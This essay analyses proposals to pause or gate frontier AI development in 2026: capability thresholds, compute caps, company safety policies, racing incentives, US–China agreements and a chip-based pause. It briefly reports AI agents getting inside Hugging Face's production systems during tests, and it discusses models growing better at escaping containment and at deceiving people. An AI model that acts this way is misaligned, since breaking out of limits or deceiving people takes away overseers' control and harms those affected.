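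Altman and Brockman set out OpenAI's proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), it has two principles. The first is to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that can rise as confidence in safety methods grows. The second is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass each capability threshold, and the first test would be whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI proposes using perplexity, alongside other tests, to set the thresholds. The proposal builds on Pachocki's essay of 22 November, which called for developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on the monitoring improvements needed before each threshold, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)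 explains. OpenAI's 2023 essay *Governance of superintelligence* had raised a related idea, a yearly limit on how fast frontier capability grows.

A developer could satisfy the second principle by proving that its model was well aligned and easy to monitor, but the first could still prohibit the model for being too far beyond human understanding. Altman and Brockman think even a perfectly aligned system might then be beyond human control. But perplexity can't show how much smarter than people a model is, because models have predicted text better than people for years. The monitoring test also needs a number for how much decline is too much, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra although it was generally harder to monitor than its predecessor.

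Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further. Their bill, unveiled on 23 September, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison. Some people at AI companies support the bill, but it is unlikely to pass Congress, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that President Trump has promised to "only encourage superintelligence".

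The bill's definitions are broad. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A court might decide that some models already on sale meet this definition. The bill would also ban "precursor" abilities, including deceiving humans, which most capable models can do if told to. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, but the text would need narrower definitions to make that clear.

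A compute cap would prohibit training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power. Its advantage is that developers know roughly how much computing power a run will use before it begins, whereas they may discover a dangerous ability only afterwards. However, a fixed cap gets weaker as training methods improve. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability each year, after three years a developer could train a model within the cap that would originally have needed up to eight times the cap.

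In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. They propose regulating large AI developers instead of particular models. This suits training and internal deployment well, because a company's duties would apply before it had a finished model. A cruder cap would limit the total number of chips developers can use. A draft U.S. Senate bill from March 2026 would stop the construction of new AI data centres but leave developers free to train on existing ones.

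| Proposal | Trigger | What it would stop | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | A frontier model is significantly more capable than earlier ones | Using the model to improve future frontier models, for 60 to 90 days at first | A government agency |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | A level set by an agency | Risky training | A government agency |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Thresholds based on perplexity and other tests | Progress past a threshold until the developer shows that its safeguards are adequate | Shared industry standards, with no enforcer named |
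| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence or precursor abilities; for the pause, advanced AI development in general | Superintelligence permanently, and advanced development until rules exist | A new federal department, with criminal penalties |
| Compute cap | A set amount of computing power | Larger training runs | A regulator that can inspect data centres |

### What should a pause exempt?

Safety researchers need capable models to study. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could barely act as agents or deceive anyone. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models. A pause that stopped researchers from using these models would waste the time it gained.

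Safety research is hard to separate from capability research because the same work often improves both. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer a model's behaviour, grew partly out of safety research and helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. A better way to catch models cheating on training tasks would make the next model more honest and more useful. Anthropic itself decides which work its 14-day rule covers.

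It might be easier to check where the results go than what the researchers intended. During the wait, a new model could run experiments on existing models, but none of its code, data or scores could be used to train a successor. An evaluator inside the company could inspect what went into the next training run. Researchers would still remember what they had learned, but the rule would prevent the new model from doing most of the work on its successor directly.

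Safety work can also be dangerous. The Hugging Face incident and AISI's July incident both happened during tests of what models could do. Safety work that is exempt from a waiting period should therefore still follow rules on containment and monitoring.

A ban on all further training could hinder efforts to fix a model. After OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, it hoped to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. Some of that training would presumably aim to make the model more honest. A regulator could allow small-scale corrective training without internet access, then require a new safety case before a larger run.

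### Does a pause store up a later jump?

Stopping one activity doesn't stop the others that contribute to progress. If a developer can't start a large training run, its researchers may still find better methods while new chips arrive. When the pause ends, the developer could combine the new methods and chips in one run and produce a much bigger jump in capability than its testers are used to.

The size of the jump would depend on the length of the pause. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, and all the progress that a pause held back arrives at once when it ends, task length would jump by about 9% after a 14-day pause, by 77% after 90 days and tenfold after a year. This is the worst case. A real pause would prevent some progress altogether, because developers learn a lot from building and using each new model.

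The effects of a pause also depend on what it covers. Amodei's waiting period would restrict the use of AI in research but let human research and chip purchases continue, so some progress would build up. A limit on data centres would leave fewer spare chips for a sudden jump in capabilities, but it would take much longer to have any effect.

This is a good argument for controlling how a pause ends. OpenAI's decision to do smaller training runs before its largest one is a sensible precedent. A regulator could limit how much larger each new run may be than the last one that passed its tests, so that a developer with many new chips would still have to use them in stages.

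### Is two weeks enough?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, finds Anthropic's 14-day wait almost absurdly short. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50 km/h. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he changes the 50 to 85.

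His arithmetic assumes that once recursive self-improvement takes off, it will take six more generations of Claude before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. He also assumes that no progress happens or builds up during the waits. The total delay is then

6 × 14 = 84 days

which is less than three months. Häggström considers these assumptions generous, and says six generations may be a gross overestimate.

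The same calculation for the legal waiting period gives 360 to 540 days (6 × 60 to 6 × 90). Amodei has written that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment. On Häggström's assumptions, the proposed law would therefore only just provide that much time. At 14 days per model, one extra year would take 26 generations.

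A fixed wait would slow development proportionally more if AI made each generation faster to build. If a generation takes 120 days, a 14-day wait makes it about 12% longer. If AI research shortens a generation to 28 days, the same wait makes it 50% longer, and a 90-day wait makes it more than four times as long. This is the best argument for using a waiting period as a speed limit, provided that developers can't do the delayed work in parallel.

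Two weeks is also little time for testing. METR usually needs at least one or two weeks just to measure a model's time horizon, which leaves little or no time to investigate a worrying result or fix the model. OpenAI's largest run was still on hold after its two-week pause, and Anthropic needed several weeks before it could resume most of its higher-risk training.

A more basic weakness is that Anthropic's wait ends on a set date, whatever the tests have found. OpenAI's September pause depended on a condition, which is more relevant to safety, but a company under pressure can decide quickly that it has met the condition. A better rule would combine the two by requiring the developer to wait a minimum time, so that outsiders could test the model, and then show that it had met the condition. The agency's power to extend Amodei's waiting period could work this way.

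Häggström's main objection is moral. He thinks a company that may be on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whether or not its competitors agree. Amodei opposes stopping because authoritarian states might build AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes developers can build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. His answer would show how much of his opposition depends on competitors and how much on his confidence in safety work.

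The value of the 84 days also depends on that confidence. They are worth 84 more days of life if disaster is coming anyway, but vastly more if they give researchers time to find a fault that would otherwise have caused it. Häggström could accept this and still ask why Anthropic chose 14 days, when a longer wait would give researchers a better chance of finding such a fault.

### Gating research when nobody can foresee the results

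Developers can't know exactly what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. Biologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer, but nobody could tell how likely this was without doing related experiments.

In July 1974, a group of scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to hold off on the most worrying experiments. The following February, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into rules for the research it funded. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside them,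 and the NIH banned a few experiments.

The rules depended mostly on where the DNA came from, which organism would receive it and how well the laboratory could contain it. A scientist knew all of this before starting, so the rules didn't depend on predicting the result of each experiment. The equivalent for AI would be to set conditions according to how much computing power a run uses, what tools and internet access the model has, and how much of the research AI agents do by themselves.

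Rules based on expected results are easier to get wrong. In 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. It lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced a review process. But some dangerous results are unexpected. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile reported that they had accidentally created a mousepox virus that could kill even some vaccinated mice. A rule based on what they expected would probably not have stopped them.

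The recombinant DNA rules turned out well. Experiments in the late 1970s suggested that the dangers were smaller than people had feared, and the NIH gradually relaxed its rules. No known epidemic has come from the research, though the rules may deserve little credit for that, because the danger may have been small all along. A pause of about seven months followed by graded precautions also did not prevent a useful technology from developing, and in 1982 US regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

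Frontier AI is a harder case for at least two reasons. First, the weakened bacteria did not get better at escaping as the research advanced, whereas each generation of AI models is better at finding holes in the systems that contain it. Developers would have to retest their containment with every new model, and could not relax the rules just because earlier models had not escaped. Second, the NIH could enforce its rules by withholding grants, but the companies that train frontier models raise their money from investors and customers. A government would therefore need a law to stop a training run and a way to detect that it was happening.

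## Do thresholds hold when companies and countries compete?

A developer that stops at a threshold may fall behind one that doesn't, so even a company that believes in its own rule has a reason to break it. Suppose companies A and B each have a model that has crossed a threshold before its safeguards are ready. Each can wait for the safeguards or go ahead without them. The numbers in this table are invented. The first in each pair is how good the outcome is for A, and the second how good it is for B.

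| | B waits | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A goes ahead | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 4 by going ahead. If B goes ahead, A gets 0 by waiting and 1 by going ahead. A therefore does better by going ahead whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 1, although each would get 3 if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to countries as well as companies.

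A common rule can change the choice if someone checks that both companies obey it. Let q be the chance that an inspector catches a company going ahead, and P the penalty, measured on the same scale as the payoffs. Going ahead then brings 4 − qP or 1 − qP, so waiting is better in both cases if

qP > 1

The penalty has to be above 2 if the inspector catches half of all violations, and above 10 if the inspector catches one in ten. According to a Reuters report cited in Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates*, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of around $2 trillion. Fines on the scale of California's, which reach $1 million, would hardly matter to a company of that size.

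A reward for waiting would work as well as a penalty for going ahead. Amodei believes one already exists and calls it the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This could easily spread a practice that requires little sacrifice, but it seems much less likely to persuade a rival to give up months of progress.

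The payoffs also depend on how dangerous the companies think their models are. If A and B each believed that going ahead alone could cause a disaster that ruined them too, their payoff for doing so might fall from 4 to 2. Each would then want to wait as long as the other did, so an inspector would only need to reassure each company that the other was waiting, not threaten them. People who disagree about the danger may therefore disagree about how much enforcement a common rule needs.

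### Anthropic's dropped promise

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety policy with thresholds, in September 2023. Williams and Freund recall in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company used to promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 drops this language. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". These measures include security strong enough to stop hackers working for a state from stealing a model.

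Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- It has a "highly capable" model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

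Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, when Anthropic would be most tempted to go ahead. "Highly capable" is also a demanding standard, which for AI research means a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. METR estimated in October that development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, which suggests that the company may be close to meeting that standard.

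Anthropic's main reason for the change was the dilemma in the table. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Governments had also moved slowly. Finally, one company might be unable to build some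 of the later safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND considers its highest security standard "currently not possible" and thinks meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies.

Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

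They also set out the case against the change. A pause would have been a sacrifice, so it would have been believable evidence that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and it might have pushed governments to act. Admitting to a high risk in a report while carrying on will not have the same effect. Some people have lost trust in Anthropic's other promises. Companies that copied its policy may now weaken their own without adding the regular risk reports and public safety goals that Anthropic introduced at the same time. And if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pressing much harder for regulation. This last criticism is somewhat weaker now that Amodei has called for binding rules.

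Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but came to think that honesty was better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They point out that the promise was never absolute. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the 2024 version extended this to any case where a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's existing safeguards also stayed in place.

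I would separate two questions here that the debate tends to run together.

 

With the new wording, Anthropic is clearly more honest about its intentions. But the new policy's thresholds offer much less restraint on the company in a close race than the old policy's appeared to.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI took a different route in its 2025 Preparedness Framework, which keeps the thresholds but allows the safeguards to change. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It sets itself these conditions:

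- It must rigorously confirm that the release has happened.
- It must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops only 50%. OpenAI could argue that attackers will use the rival's model anyway, and lower its own standard to 60%. It would then let through 40 times as many dangerous requests as before. The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but how far OpenAI can lower its standard still depends on how careless that developer is. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the second condition, although the public notice would give outsiders a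 chance to object.

### Did nine of twelve companies move their thresholds?

A summary line in The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* claims that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds and then moved them as competition increased. The line cites no source, but its numbers match METR's December 2025 count, in which nine of twelve companies with frontier safety policies had committed to conditions for halting a deployment. That count did not measure whether companies went back on their commitments. The claim may be a garbled version of it and remains unverified. Checking it would require comparing successive versions of all twelve policies and finding out why each one changed.

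The evidence is better for single cases. Anthropic's earlier policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model reached it, Anthropic promised to explain how it had made the risks acceptable. According to Williams and Freund, the February policy drops that threshold and keeps only the higher one, for compressing two years of progress into one. Some changes of this kind have causes other than competition. In 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, because it had decided that the level of ability it had chosen didn't need them.

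In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training for weeks without a promise that the other would wait. This is evidence against the table's prediction that both would go ahead. The Hugging Face incident may have changed the payoffs, since another break-in could have brought lawsuits and harsher laws. The summer pauses also probably overlapped, so neither company gave the other much of a head start. The pauses show that a developer will sometimes accept a delay of weeks, which is much shorter than a year.

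### What have companies and governments agreed?

By early December 2026 there were several collective efforts, none of which legally required a developer to stop at a threshold.

| Effort | Status | Force |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Published 28 July 2026 | A request to the US government |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed 29 September 2026 | Voluntary |
| US–China incident channel | Agreed in September 2026 | A political agreement, with the details still to settle |
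| Manchester Compact | Proposed by Britain for November 2027 | None yet |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Version 2.0 published in September 2025 | Guidance |

In the letter, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to back international work on technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). It had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz wrote *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* a day later, and 1,324 when Willison (2026) described it on 2 August. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The signers wanted the ability to slow down if that became necessary, which is easier to support than slowing down now. They also acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone.

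President Trump and six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, and the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes a line that leaves room for a later law: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

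The accord's reported terms include no shared threshold and no duty to wait. They do call for outside auditors at every company, which could make a common rule easier to verify if the companies adopted one. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. If they used those meetings to discuss a joint slowdown, they might want an exemption from competition law, which generally stops rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce.

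### Can the United States and China agree?

Amodei has proposed several levels of agreement with rival states, which the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists in order of difficulty. The easiest is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body, is harder. A speed limit on models that improve themselves is harder still.

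The agreement the two governments reached in September 2026 is more modest than any of these. They will set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and hold talks on risks and benefits. The American and Chinese statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "SI" for "AI".

Such a channel could matter if, for example, American AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid and Washington had to convince Beijing quickly that it wasn't an attack. But neither statement defines an incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Even then,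 neither government could warn the other until the company involved had detected the incident. OpenAI took nine days to realise that its agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems.

The channel doesn't commit either country to slow down. "United States of America is not going to be putting on brakes," Trump told reporters after the summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the US was ahead by at least a year. If he is right, American companies could all wait three months and still be at least nine months ahead. Amodei similarly argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. The case for a short joint delay is weaker if the lead is only a few months, or if China can steal the best models.

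In November, Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the agreement had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Three days before the meeting, the US had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

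China's 2017 national AI plan called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. At the White House in September, Xi said the US and China should ensure that AI is "always under human control", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), and he repeated the aim in Shenzhen. But Chinese officials also use "controllable" to describe technology that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers.

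The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2025, covers the loss of human control over AI, but it is guidance rather than law. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a framework that is closer to the Western company policies. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits that models should not cross. The framework is voluntary, and in late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

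Some Chinese commentators distrust American calls for a slowdown. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told Global Times, a state-run newspaper, that the leading companies wanted to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for everyone else. The newspaper pointed out that Anthropic was still signing large deals for computing power, including one for $45 billion. Global Times is arguing a case, but the suspicion is understandable, because Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the US keeps its restrictions on chip exports. A Chinese official could reasonably see that as a request to stay behind.

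### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
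- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, kept out of the hands of bad actors.

The first of these is close to a definition of risk controllability, though it doesn't include a limit on acceptable risk. AISI is due to publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

The compact would need American support, but in September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, as quoted in Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The leaders also wouldn't sign until November 2027. At the current pace, the length of tasks that models can complete would have grown about tenfold by then. Burnham accepts that the world can't wait that long, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace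 human control, calls for global action*.

### What would verification need?

Two countries that expect to deal with each other for years have a reason to keep an agreement even without a court to enforce it. Suppose they play the game in the first table once a month for 24 months, and each will go ahead for good once it catches the other cheating. A country that cheats gains 1 for every month the cheating stays hidden (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 for every month after that (1 instead of 3). Cheating therefore benefits a country only if it stays hidden for more than 16 of the 24 months.

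This reasoning fails if a few months alone at the frontier would give one side a permanent advantage, because the other side could no longer punish it. Anthropic recognised this danger when it called for a system of collective pauses in June 2026. "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos," it wrote, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*. It added that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". Inspectors would therefore have to find a violation while the training run was still going on.

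They would need to know where the advanced chips are, whether anyone is using them to train a model, and how large the training run is. Software can't easily hide the chips themselves. Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in Mint in 2026 that training a model well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. A cheat would have to convince the world for all that time that the chips were doing something else, such as answering customers' questions.

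Inspectors would also need staff and money. The American counterpart of Britain's AISI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. Rival companies could do some of the checking, since they have the expertise and a strong motive to catch cheating, but they might also learn one another's secrets.

### A pause built into the chips

The Berkeley professors belong to a group of researchers who think a global pause on frontier training is feasible and could last a decade or more. They call their proposal a "hardwired pause". It would work in roughly this order:

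1. Governments halt production of chips that can train frontier models.
2. Manufacturers make chips that can run approved models but are impractical for training new ones. Some would have a model's weights built into the hardware.
3. As the new chips become plentiful, countries phase out the old ones.
4. Scientists who need chips for training use them in internationally governed "preserves", for declared and transparent research.

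The proposal depends on how few companies can make advanced chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. Governments could therefore watch a handful of factories instead of every data centre in the world.

Businesses could keep using AI during a pause on new models. Chips built for one model already exist, but few customers want them because a better model soon replaces the one the chip runs. A pause would remove that drawback.

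The professors acknowledge several difficulties. American and Chinese leaders may lack the patience for a long agreement. Countries might not trust one another without a thorough census of existing chips. Inspectors would have to monitor chip factories strictly. The companies whose models won approval could become monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position.

The census would have to find almost every chip. If the world had 10 million chips suitable for training and inspectors found 98% of them, 200,000 would still be missing, which might be enough for a frontier run. Better training methods would also weaken the pause, as they would a compute cap. If they halved the number of chips a run needs every year, a run that takes 200,000 chips today would take only about 200 after ten years. A pause would presumably slow the discovery of such methods, because researchers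 would have fewer chips for experiments, but they could still use AI models to help look for them. The professors say the length of the pause depends on how fast training becomes more efficient.

Building a model into a chip also makes it hard to repair. Developers now retrain their models when users find a new jailbreak. With fixed weights, they would have to add filters or other software around the model, or replace the chips. A regulator would need to be very confident in a model before approving millions of copies that nobody could retrain.

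Finally, both governments would have to give up something they value. The United States would have to retire the large stock of chips behind its lead, and China would have to stop developing its own training chips, even though American export controls now give it a strong reason to want them.
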